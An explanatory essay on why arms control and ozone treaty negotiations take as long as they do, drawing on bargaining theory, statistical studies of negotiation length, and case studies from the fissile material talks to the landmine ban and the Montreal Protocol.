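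Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons avoided the problem by allowing it to enter into force once any 50 states had ratified it. It opened for signature in September 2017 and entered into force in January 2021. By late 2026 it had 75 parties, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states planned to attend its first review conference, according to Kommersant's *Чего с них ДЗЯть-то* (2026). A treaty that doesn't require ratification by particular states can enter into force quickly, but it may bind only states that didn't have the weapons it bans.

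## What do bargaining theory and statistics say about delay?

Legislatures and entry-into-force clauses cause the delay after states adopt a text. Economists and political scientists have also studied the earlier stage, when governments negotiate the terms. Some have modeled these negotiations mathematically, and others have measured how long they lasted in samples of a hundred or more agreements.

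### Why a lasting treaty is worth a longer fight

In the 1980s many scholars compared cooperation between states to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Players who expect to meet again can punish cheating later, so both have a reason to keep their word. These scholars called this expectation the shadow of the future and concluded that a longer shadow makes cooperation easier.

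Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, objected that this leaves out a step. Before states can keep or break an agreement, they have to choose one from many, and they usually disagree about which. A long shadow of the future helps them enforce a treaty, but it also makes them bargain harder. A favourable clause in a treaty that will last for decades benefits a government for that whole time, so the government may accept some years without any treaty to get it.

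Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition. Two states choose between two possible texts. Each prefers a different one but would rather accept the other side's text than have none, so each waits for the other to give in.

A simplified version with two equal states shows how this produces delay. Suppose each year without a treaty leaves a state worse off by c than it would be under the other side's text. Its own preferred text is worth d more a year than the other side's, and the treaty will last T years. A state that holds out successfully therefore gains dT.

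Neither state knows when the other will give in. Let h be the rate per year at which the other side concedes. Holding out for a short extra time s then brings an expected gain of h × s × dT, at a cost of c × s. If the gain were larger than the cost, a state would certainly keep waiting, and if it were smaller, it would concede at once. A stand-off of uncertain length is possible only if the two are equal:

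h × dT = c, so h = c / (dT)

Either state may be the first to concede, so the stand-off ends at twice this rate, 2c/(dT). The average wait is one divided by the rate:

expected delay = dT / (2c)

With c = 1 and d = 0.5, states would take an average of five years to agree on a 20-year treaty and 1.25 years to agree on a five-year treaty.

These figures are only illustrative. The formula assumes that there are just two texts, that each state knows the other's costs, that benefits in twenty years count as much as benefits now, and that the treaty runs for its full term however late it starts. It also leaves out the possibility, which the game allows, that one side concedes immediately. Dropping the full-term assumption makes a modest difference. If the benefits end on a fixed date, the prize shrinks while the states argue, and the expected delay becomes dT/(d + 2c), or four years instead of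 five for the longer treaty.

Fearon's own version has no fixed term, but leaders discount future benefits. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The states then have a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average delay is one year. With a discount rate of 2 per cent a year, the same formula gives an average delay of five years.

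### When waiting is not the problem

In this game, states concede at a constant rate, so the time they have already spent arguing doesn't predict how much longer they will need. Real negotiations don't follow this pattern. If all twelve talks dated earlier had ended at one constant rate, with a median of 3.1 years, fewer than two in a hundred would still be open after 18 years. Two of the twelve, on fissile material and weapons in space, have stayed open that long.

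Fearon argues that governments have nothing to gain from bargaining seriously over terms if they expect that nobody could enforce any of the possible agreements. They may instead discuss how to improve monitoring, sign something vague, or not talk at all. A researcher who studies only serious negotiations will therefore find few in which enforcement was the main obstacle, even if doubts about enforcement prevented many others from starting.

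States that are waiting for better terms can also be hard to distinguish from states that do not want a treaty. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon takes this as evidence of a war of attrition, in which Washington accepted the cost of an arms race because it expected Moscow to give in first. Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, concluded from the same period that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get. If he is right, no text would have been acceptable to both sides, and a war of attrition does not explain the delay.

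Dulles's memo supports Fearon's argument, but Dulles was more interested in using arms control talks to win over public opinion than in reaching agreements. People in the American government held both attitudes during the test ban talks, when the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed about whether a ban was worth having.

The assumption of only two texts seems the weakest part of the model. States can usually compromise, and in simple bargaining models with full information they do so immediately. When each side hides how much it would concede, some models predict long delays and others almost none. Fearon admits that theory does not settle the question. Still, the 1963 dispute over three or seven inspections looked very much like a war of attrition, although the sides could have chosen four, five or six. Fearon suggests that governments may find it difficult to make new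 offers because they first need the consent of ministries and interest groups at home.

How long a treaty lasts cannot explain much of the variation in negotiating time among the nine concluded treaties, because only the Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term. The formula's other terms differed more. For example, d was small for the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, because the United States and the Soviet Union had little to gain by holding out. Duration alone also cannot explain why President Carter's test ban talks failed. His government cut its proposal from a permanent ban to three years, which should have made agreement much quicker.

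### What larger samples show

In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) tested Fearon's prediction on a random sample of international agreements on different subjects. States took twice as long to negotiate agreements without a fixed term as those with one or those they expected to be short-lived for other reasons.

The difference is in the direction Fearon's argument implies, but it is smaller than the simplified formula suggests. Without discounting, the formula gives an endless delay for a permanent treaty. At a discount rate of about 7 per cent, a permanent treaty would be worth only twice as much as a ten-year one, and the formula would give a delay twice as long. That rate is plausible for a government, but nobody chose it before seeing the result.

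Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that states use fixed terms more often when they are less certain how an agreement will affect them. The two groups of agreements may therefore differ in other ways. The comparison understates how much time a fixed term saves if uncertain subjects take longer to negotiate, but overstates it if states tend to use fixed terms for narrow, routine business. Because the sample mixes many subjects, the doubling may not apply to arms control.

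Gilligan and Simonelli's *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (2006) introduced a database of 170 multilateral agreements that recorded how long states negotiated, how many took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli's *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (2011) analysed data on 168 agreements and found that when an intergovernmental organisation, such as the UN, made the first proposal, negotiations took longer on security but less time on other subjects.

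This does not necessarily mean that such organisations slow down security talks. Powerful states can propose the security treaties they want, so organisations may more often propose the ones those states do not want. On trade or the environment, an organisation's staff may save governments time by drafting a treaty when none of them objects to having one. The treaties in the earlier tables are a poor test of these explanations, since governments first proposed nearly all of them.

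The best data on individual negotiations come from trade. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the days when governments announced that talks would begin and that they had reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months. They also estimated how features of the countries changed the rate at which unfinished talks reached a deal.

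By their estimates, doubling the number of partners lowers that rate by about 36 per cent, and including countries from more than one region halves it. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. The countries' populations, the gap between their incomes and the amount they already exported to each other had no measurable effect.

Moser and Rose included only agreements that governments had signed, so if large groups fail to agree more often, adding countries hinders negotiations more than they estimate.

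Trade talks also take longer when an agreement goes further into domestic policy and when governments face more political constraints at home, according to *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*. It is less clear whether a wide gap between opening positions causes delay. *Seal the Deal?* (Lechner and Wüthrich, 2016), a draft based on 198 trade negotiations, found that the gap affected whether countries began talks but not how long the talks lasted. The published version reports an effect on both. The two versions used much the same data, which is a reason for caution about any single finding in this field.

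### Does every additional state cause delay?

The worldwide trade rounds, in which governments cut tariffs together, seem to show that negotiations take longer with more participants. In 1947, 23 governments finished the first round in six months, while the Uruguay Round, with 123, took 91 months. Moser and Rose write that the length grew consistently with the number of participants, but their own figures include exceptions. One round with 38 governments took seven months, and the next two, with 26 each, took 16 and 22. Their column for VoxEU, an economics website, reproduces a different count that gives the second 26-government round ten months instead of 22. The later rounds also covered far more subjects, which may be another reason they took longer.

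*Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2020) argues that having more parties causes delay mainly when everyone has to agree. In its model, each player can announce before a round of talks that it will refuse anything below a certain share. Some of these ultimatums fail, for example because the player finds a way to back out. One player then proposes a deal and the others vote.

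Under a unanimity rule, players have a reason to issue ultimatums because no deal can be made without them, and the expected delay grows with the number of players. The delay disappears under any majority rule, even one that requires all but one player to agree, because players don't demand too much when doing so risks being left out of the deal.

A rough calculation shows how quickly delay can grow with the number of states. Suppose each ultimatum has an even chance of surviving a round, and agreement is possible only when no more than one of the proposer's partners still holds to its ultimatum. Three states would need 1.3 rounds on average, five about three, and ten 51. Real diplomats can compromise between rounds, so the steep rise matters more than the exact figures.

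Häge's working paper *The Duration of Multilateral Negotiations in the Council of the European Union* reaches a similar result about the number of negotiators by simulation. The simulated negotiators move towards nearby groups until their group is large enough to block a decision, and they are more likely to move if they are impatient or about to lose a vote. Adding negotiators or making them more patient lengthened the talks, but splitting them into opposed camps had no effect. That last result is hard to accept, because the studies of real EU laws that Häge reviews agree that differences between governments cause delay. They also agree that majority voting shortens the process.

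Arms control differs from these cases because a majority can adopt a text without a state but cannot make that state give up its weapons. Fearon notes that the threat of exclusion restrains only states that are not essential to the agreement. For example, moving the test ban treaty from Geneva to the General Assembly got around India's objection in about three weeks, but the treaty still needs India's ratification. The number of states whose participation is essential therefore seems more important than the number taking part in the negotiations.

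A consensus rule does not always cause deadlock, even among the essential states. The UN space committee in 1966 and the Conference on Disarmament in 1992 both worked by consensus and produced treaties.

### Inspections that reveal too much

In Fearon's model, an agreement is enforceable only if states can detect cheating soon enough. Let a be the yearly gain from cheating unnoticed, z the yearly value of the agreement to a state that keeps it, k the yearly loss once both sides have stopped complying, and r the rate at which leaders discount the future. The longest detection time at which honesty still pays is:

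maximum detection time = (1/r) × ln[(a + k) / (a − z)]

With a = 2, z = 0.5, k = 1 and r = 0.1, this gives just under seven years. A state whose deal was worth only 0.2 a year would be tempted to cheat if detection took more than about five years. The numbers are again invented, but the example helps explain why unequal treaties need better verification. It also suggests how weak the biological convention was, since about twenty years passed between when the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme and when Yeltsin announced that he was ending it.

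The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to expose cheating may also reveal military secrets. An inspector who counts missiles learns where they are, and an enemy could use that knowledge in an attack. States can agree only if some level of inspection would expose cheating without endangering the state being inspected. When no such level exists, both sides may prefer an arms race to a treaty, even if both intend to comply.

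This explains Soviet behaviour in the test ban talks better than an intention to cheat does. In a conversation that Fearon cites, Averell Harriman assured Khrushchev that American inspectors would not spy. Khrushchev compared them to a mouse in a room with cheese and said, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." The United States had similar fears about its spy satellites in 1962 and its secret military sites in 1991.

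Negotiators got past the problem by changing the method of inspection. Distant instruments could monitor the partial test ban without anyone entering Soviet territory. Satellites later let the superpowers count each other's missiles. Fearon finds that their talks then stalled over which missiles to count and how many each side could keep. The chemical convention let a host cover sensitive equipment. Part of the time states spend negotiating verification may therefore go to finding a method that reveals enough about cheating and little about anything else.

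Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this reasoning to dual-use technology. They ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and industry use it. If a weapon looks different from its civilian counterparts, inspectors can check it without learning much else. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer access. That may be tolerable at a few special plants, but when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, close access exposes much that is unrelated to the treaty. Agreement should be hardest when a technology is both difficult to distinguish and widely used.

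The failed biological protocol fits this description, and satellites that can approach other satellites to repair them present a similar problem. Plants that enrich uranium can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, but there are few of them, and international inspectors already visit many. Chemical weapons are in between, because industry uses some of the ingredients but not the filled shells.

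States agreed quickly on the Biological Weapons Convention, but that treaty has no inspections, so it doesn't contradict the theory. The theory explains why there is no verified ban better than it explains why there is no ban at all.

### What negotiators believe

The statistical studies contain little about arms control, so Bennett's 21 interviews are a useful addition. He concludes that success depends on years of preparation, a favourable political moment and, usually, a disaster or imminent threat. Trust between the parties makes the process smoother, but they can manage without it if the treaty serves their interests.

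Bennett finds that most successful treaties outside the nuclear field limit weapons that armies no longer need much, at least compared with the alternatives. Such weapons can become useful again, as he says landmines and cluster munitions arguably have because of the war in Ukraine. He also finds that states are much less likely to agree on dual-use technology, because its owners' intentions are harder to judge.

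Bennett also concludes that treaties on weapons of mass destruction seem more likely to succeed than those on lesser weapons, although more is at stake. He argues that treaties on lesser weapons involve more governments, many with few resources, so there are more opportunities for deadlock. He also places great importance on the chair, who decides when to split the talks into smaller groups and often writes the final compromise.

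Practitioners can describe events inside a negotiation that databases don't record. But they may remember the events just before an agreement as its causes and forget similar events that produced no agreement. Bennett examined ten largely successful treaties from the 35 he had identified, and he says his interviewees were mostly Western. His method can show that disasters preceded many treaties, but not how often a disaster leads to one.

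### The explanations against the treaties

The table lists the treaties and unfinished talks by negotiating time. "Decisive states" are those whose refusal would have left the treaty with little effect, and "military value" is the value to those states of what they had to give up. Most of these entries are judgements, and knowing which talks succeeded may bias them.

| Treaty | Negotiating time | Decisive states | Military value | Verification | Civilian use | Shock | Preparatory work |
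|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | 6 m | 2 | Low | None in orbit | Some | None | Principles of 1963 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 11 m | 3 | Moderate | States' own instruments | Little | Cuban missile crisis | Expert study and three years of talks |
| IAEA Statute | 1 y 10 m | 3 to 5 | Low | Inspectors | Wide | None | Little |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 2 y 5 m | 3 | Low for the West | None | Wide | None | Little |
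| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2 y 10 m | 2 and their main allies | Low for the superpowers, high for some others | Inspectors | Wide | China's first test | UN resolutions |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 3 y 1 m | 8 | High, then falling | Sensors and inspectors | Little | End of the Cold War | Seismic research since 1976 |
| Liability Convention | 8 y | 2 and likely victims | None | None | Wide | None | Little |
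| Moon Agreement | 8 y 6 m | 2 and developing countries | Low | Mutual visits | Little so far | None | Outer Space Treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 8 y 6 m | 2 and industrial countries | High, then falling | Inspectors | Wide | Halabja, end of the Cold War | Talks since 1968 |
| *Biological weapons protocol* | over 6 y 11 m | Many | Low for the West | Inspectors | Wide | Discovery of secret programmes | Study of 21 measures |
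| *Fissile material treaty* | over 31 y 6 m | Up to 9 | High for some | Inspectors | Wide | End of the Cold War | Existing IAEA methods |
| *Treaty on weapons in space* | over 18 y 7 m | At least 4 | High | None in the draft | Wide | Chinese satellite test in 2007 | Committee from 1985 to 1994 |

Having few decisive states helped in several quick negotiations but did not guarantee speed. The three governments that agreed on the partial test ban in 1963 had failed to reach agreement for years before that. The Liability Convention took eight years, although it depended mainly on two powers. The text of the comprehensive test ban took only about three years, despite eight decisive states. That treaty has still not entered into force because of the number of states whose consent it needs.

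Military value explains more. States moved fairly quickly when giving up something they had little use for, and slowly when giving up chemical weapons or the means to attack satellites. The Liability Convention and the Moon Agreement contradict this explanation, because each took more than eight years but limited no important weapon. Governments were arguing over who would pay for accidents in the first case and who would profit from mining in the second. An explanation based on the size of the stake, whether military or financial, fits these cases too and is closer to Fearon's theory.

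The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention even though it evidently valued the weapons, and it could keep them because the treaty provided no inspectors. A quick agreement is therefore poor evidence that every party has lost interest in a weapon, unless the treaty also provides a way to check compliance.

Verification is less closely linked to delay than is often assumed. The four concluded treaties with international inspectors took a median of just under three years to negotiate, against 2 years 5 months for the five without. Leaving out the Liability Convention and the Moon Agreement lowers the median without inspectors to 11 months, but that figure is based on only three treaties. Verification probably causes the most delay when the stakes are high and the technology is hard to inspect. Negotiators had less to invent for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which used an existing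 agency, and for the test ban, which used a network that scientists had already tried out.

Civilian use alone does not determine the pace either. Nuclear energy has wide civilian uses, yet states took less than two years to negotiate the creation of an agency to inspect it. Vaynman and Volpe's version explains more because they also consider whether inspectors can tell civilian from military uses. It helps explain why the biological protocol failed after the chemical convention had succeeded. But it cannot explain why the chemical convention came in 1992 rather than 1980, since relations between the superpowers had changed much more than the technology.

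Shocks are the least reliable explanation. The partial test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, but states took more than four years after the Halabja gas attack to adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention. The debris from China's 2007 satellite test has not led to a treaty, and states agreed on the Outer Space Treaty without a disaster. Bennett's interviewees may well be right that governments react to danger, but governments react in different ways, and some conclude that they need more weapons.

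There is better evidence that preparatory work speeds up negotiations, at least once governments are willing to agree. The negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty took nine articles largely from texts they had approved in 1963. Part of this advantage comes from how negotiating time is measured, because it excludes the years spent on those texts. And preparation was not enough for the biological protocol, whose negotiators began with a detailed study of possible measures and rejected the result seven years later.

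The best-supported explanation is that pace depends on how much states have at stake and whether compliance can be checked without too great a burden. The IAEA Statute shows one way to make inspection more acceptable. It dealt with a widely used technology and gave inspectors unusual powers, but a government had to accept inspection only if it wanted the agency's help or asked for safeguards itself. Under most of the later treaties, states were to open their facilities in return for a promise that others would do the same, which is a less tangible benefit than a reactor or uranium.

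## What has made negotiations faster, and what did speed cost?

The Conference on Disarmament last adopted a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in 1992, and its talks have produced no treaty text since the 1996 test ban. Governments that wanted quicker results have since negotiated elsewhere, under rules that give no single state a veto. They banned landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons this way, each time without most of the main military powers. The treaty that protects the ozone layer was also negotiated fairly quickly, and every country eventually joined it.

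### Thirty-one years without talks on fissile material

A fissile material treaty would ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. Gerald Shannon, a Canadian ambassador, worked out the negotiating mandate that the Conference on Disarmament accepted in March 1995. The mandate was for a verifiable ban, but it left open whether the treaty would also cover material that states had already made. This let governments agree to negotiate without settling their main dispute.

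A committee started work in August 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, but it met for only a few weeks and the Conference did not renew it. The dispute between China and the United States over space weapons then held up the talks. In 2004 the American government decided that nobody could verify a ban effectively, and two years later it proposed a text without inspections. The Conference finally agreed on a programme of work in May 2009 that included negotiations on fissile material. Pakistan then blocked the programme and has opposed the talks ever since.

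Pakistan has less fissile material than India. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their usual restrictions, so it can run civilian reactors on imported uranium and save its own for weapons. A ban that covered only future production would make Pakistan's disadvantage permanent. The Pacific Forum, a research institute, identifies this as the central objection. In 2025 Pakistan told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the Shannon mandate had "outlived its utility" and that the treaty's main supporters would give up nothing under it.

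According to CISS (2026), a Pakistani research institute, an American representative noted that China was the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers without a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons. Under a treaty banning production, the other four would mostly be promising to continue what they already do. But blocking the treaty also leaves India free to produce more, so Pakistan's position makes sense only if it expects to narrow the gap with India or wants to keep the option of trying.

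Pakistan is not the only reason for the deadlock. Its former ambassador Zamir Akram, quoted by Dawn, pointed out that the Conference has no consensus on nuclear disarmament or security guarantees either. It is also hard to tell from the record who is blocking what. Dalbert's *No action on CD/1952* describes how the Conference's Iranian president dropped a draft work programme in June 2013 although no delegation had formally opposed it. Some governments may find it convenient that Pakistan objects first.

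In March 2022 the members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" in a decision reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Pakistan took over the presidency for the end of the 2026 session, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan takes helm at UN disarmament body* (2026). The post rotates alphabetically, so this does not suggest a change of policy.

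### Five agreements made elsewhere

The table dates five agreements by the same rules as the earlier treaties, whose median negotiating time was 2 years 10 months.

| Treaty | First draft or mandate | Adoption | Negotiating time | Time to entry into force | Important states outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban | Late 1996, Austrian draft | 18 Sep 1997 | about 10 m | 1 y 3 m | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan |
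| Cluster munitions ban | 23 Feb 2007, Oslo Declaration | 30 May 2008 | 1 y 3 m | 1 y 8 m | The same five |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition | 23 Dec 2016, Assembly mandate | 7 Jul 2017 | 6 m | 3 y 4 m | All nine nuclear-armed states and all of NATO |
| Vienna Convention on ozone | May 1981, UN mandate | 22 Mar 1985 | 3 y 10 m | 3 y 6 m | None today |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 22 Mar 1985, conference mandate | 16 Sep 1987 | 2 y 6 m | 1 y 4 m | None today; China until 1991, India until 1992 |

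The start date of the cluster munitions talks is open to dispute. The Oslo Declaration committed 46 states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 but did not assign the negotiations to an existing body. Counting from the first draft text, in May 2007, would shorten the measured length of the talks to about a year.

### Landmines: admit only those who want a ban

A 1980 convention on conventional weapons restricts mines, and its members decide by consensus. When they tightened its rules on mines in May 1996, more than 40 states wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines but could not get one. Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa that October. In his closing speech, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet drafted.

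Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, describe what followed. They attended the final conference for the International Committee of the Red Cross. Austria circulated a draft within weeks and had revised it twice by June 1997, when governments met in Brussels. Only governments that supported a declaration committing them to a comprehensive ban could vote at the final conference in Oslo, and the rest could attend only as observers. In Brussels, 97 of the 156 states present signed the declaration. The Oslo rules also allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus failed, so an opponent could neither block the text nor easily join the talks to weaken it. The conference agreed on the treaty in less than the three weeks scheduled.

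Negotiators were flexible about deadlines but not about exceptions. They extended the time for destroying stocks from one year in the first draft to four, and the time for clearing mined land from five years to ten, with further extensions for badly affected countries. The United States asked for exceptions for the Korean peninsula and for anti-personnel mines packaged with anti-tank mines. The other delegations discussed the Korean request at great length but refused both, and the United States did not join the treaty.

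They also saved time on verification. At a meeting Germany hosted on the subject in Bonn, some governments wanted a system like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Red Cross favoured investigating reported mine use but urged governments not to let verification delay the ban. The treaty requires regular reports from its members and allows fact-finding missions. Campaigners took on much of the monitoring and publish an annual survey.

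That survey, Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), reports that 94 parties have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. It lists twelve states outside the treaty that still make mines or reserve the right to, though only four appeared to be actively producing them. These are large practical results for a treaty with such light verification, but the states that joined were presumably those that found mines easiest to give up.

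### Leaving before a war

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. All five cited the military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). They were the first states to leave. Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to 162 parties.

Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to the 2026 Landmine Monitor, as reported in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Poland's mines alone would equal more than a quarter of the number the treaty's parties have destroyed since the 1990s.

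The Mine Ban Treaty's withdrawal clause helps explain the timing of withdrawals. A state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out, it remains bound until the conflict ends. At a meeting in Vienna in February 1997, some governments wanted no right of withdrawal at all, because a state might use it during a war, when compliance mattered most. Negotiators later agreed on the clause in Oslo as a compromise. It gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine, already at war, could not leave, and in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow suspension (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

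Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. The absence of this major power left its mines outside the treaty and eventually led some of its neighbours to withdraw.

### Cluster munitions: the same method ten years later

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which fail to explode and remain dangerous for years. In November 2006 the members of the same 1980 convention refused to start negotiating a ban. On the last day of their conference, Norway announced that it would organise talks outside the convention.

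The UN Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012) shows how closely Norway and its partners followed the landmine model. They set a deadline, wrote the drafts themselves and took them to meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. Only states that had supported a declaration in Wellington could take part in the final conference in Dublin. The conference's president presented a compromise text on 28 May 2008, and all 107 participating states adopted it two days later.

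Unlike the landmine negotiators, those who negotiated the cluster munitions treaty made some concessions to countries with powerful allies. The treaty lets members take part in military operations with states that still use these weapons, and its definition of cluster munitions excludes certain weapons with a few guided submunitions. These provisions made it easier for NATO members such as Britain and Germany to join.

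The parties had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. But Russia has used cluster munitions heavily in Ukraine since 2022, Ukraine has used them too, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in July 2023. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025.

The ban may also have prevented a weaker agreement with the main powers. In 2011 the United States and others backed a new protocol to the 1980 convention that would have prohibited only older cluster munitions. Many parties to the 2008 treaty objected that it would legitimise the newer ones, and the talks failed. The protocol might have removed a large number of weapons from the biggest arsenals, although many were already near the end of their useful life.

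### Nuclear weapons: a conference that can vote

Supporters of a nuclear ban worked through the General Assembly instead of a separate group of willing states. On 23 December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to hold a conference open to every member. The conference followed the Assembly's rules, so two thirds of those voting could adopt a text. It met for one week in March 2017 and about three weeks in June and July, and approved the treaty by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against.

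The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons. Its negotiators left the design of a system for verifying the destruction of a nuclear arsenal to an international authority that the parties would designate later. This was a sensible way to save time, since no state with an arsenal was present to negotiate the details, but it also gave nuclear-armed governments another reason to call the treaty impractical.

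No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty or given up a weapon under it. Governments seldom acknowledged it at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference, according to Inter Press Service (2026), though United Nations records show that the last draft of the conference's final document, which was not adopted, did mention it. Campaigners point to pension funds that have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. That may be an early sign of a new norm, but it has not yet affected the size of any arsenal.

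### Ozone: agree on little, then tighten

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, could damage the ozone layer, which absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. The UN Environment Programme ordered work on a treaty in 1981. Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed limits on CFCs in 1983, but governments could not agree on them. The United States wanted other countries to restrict CFCs in spray cans, as it had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its own companies little at first.

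Governments therefore adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, which did not require them to reduce CFCs. It requires them to cooperate on research and exchange information, and it allows them to add protocols with specific limits. The conference also asked the UN Environment Programme to prepare a protocol on CFCs, if possible by 1987. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

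Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986 and took nine months. O'Brien and Gowan (2012), in *What Makes International Agreements Work*, note that the negotiators kept to a narrow problem and did some of the work in small groups. The protocol required richer countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s, a compromise reached before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone loss.

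The two stages together took over six years, from the 1981 mandate to the protocol, which was not especially quick. The method's advantage came afterwards, because two thirds of the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, provided they also meet conditions meant to balance different groups of countries. The new limits bind every party after six months without another ratification. In just over five years, the parties went from a 50 per cent cut in CFC use to a complete and fairly imminent ban. In June 1990 they agreed to end CFC use in richer countries by 2000, and in November 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

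Adding new chemicals is slower, because each government has to ratify the change. Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs, do not harm ozone but warm the climate. In 2009, several countries proposed covering them, but the parties did not agree until October 2016. A procedure for quick adjustments cannot settle a dispute over who should give up a valuable product.

### Why the Montreal Protocol was both quick and universal

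A few companies in a handful of industrial countries made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. In 1986 DuPont indicated that it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. American firms already expected restrictions at home and preferred rules that would also bind their European competitors. The largest producers could therefore hope to profit from selling substitutes, a prospect that weapons makers rarely have when a treaty restricts their products.

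The United States also had good reason to act even if other countries did not. Its environmental agency estimated in 1988 that the protocol would bring the country benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had cut CFCs on its own, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. The estimates depend on the value placed on a life and on very long forecasts, but even with large errors the benefits would exceed the cost. Governments considering a ban on a weapon, by contrast, usually expect that acting alone would leave them worse off.

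The protocol also made it expensive to stay outside. Its parties had to stop importing CFCs from outsiders, and later stopped exporting CFCs to them and importing products that contained CFCs. A simple calculation shows how this could attract members. Suppose switching to substitutes costs a country C a year, its trade in the affected goods is worth T, parties to the protocol account for a share s of that trade, and the country receives a payment P if it joins. Joining pays if:

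T × s + P > C

The country therefore joins once the parties' share of the trade exceeds (C − P)/T. In an invented example where switching costs 3 and the trade is worth 10, the threshold is 30 per cent, and a payment of 1 lowers it to 20 per cent. Each new member raises the parties' share and makes it more costly for the rest to stay out. The formula leaves out the benefit of a healthier ozone layer, which countries would mostly enjoy even if they stayed out.

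Developing countries with low CFC use received ten extra years to meet the limits. China and India still stayed out, because they expected to need many more refrigerators and did not want to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover the extra cost of switching, starting with $160 million for three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The timing suggests that the fund was the deciding factor, though the trade rules probably mattered too.

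The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. This rule ensured that the protocol covered most consumption from the start, and no country could block it alone unless it consumed more than a third of the total. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by contrast, cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a fixed list ratify it, so any one of them can block it.

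Parties have since ended nearly all production of the chemicals the protocol originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that somebody was again producing a banned CFC. They later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. As with nuclear tests, instruments outside the country could detect a violation, so the parties did not need to negotiate access to every factory.

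### Does a norm reach the states that stay outside?

Supporters of quick treaties argue that states eventually follow the rule even if they never sign. Maslen and Herby point out that some states took decades to ratify the Geneva Protocol on gas, and that two major powers voted against a ban on expanding bullets in 1899, yet most states observed both agreements. American policy on landmines offers more recent support. Between 1997 and 2024, the United States produced no new anti-personnel mines, gave none to other countries, and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, according to Abramson. It also paid more than any other country for clearing mines.

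But the United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision. It may have made the decision harder to reverse. Bennett finds that a treaty's effect is hard to identify in general, because a treaty may create a norm or only record an existing one. American restraint also proved easy to abandon. The Biden administration gave Ukraine mines in late 2024, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use them anywhere in the world.

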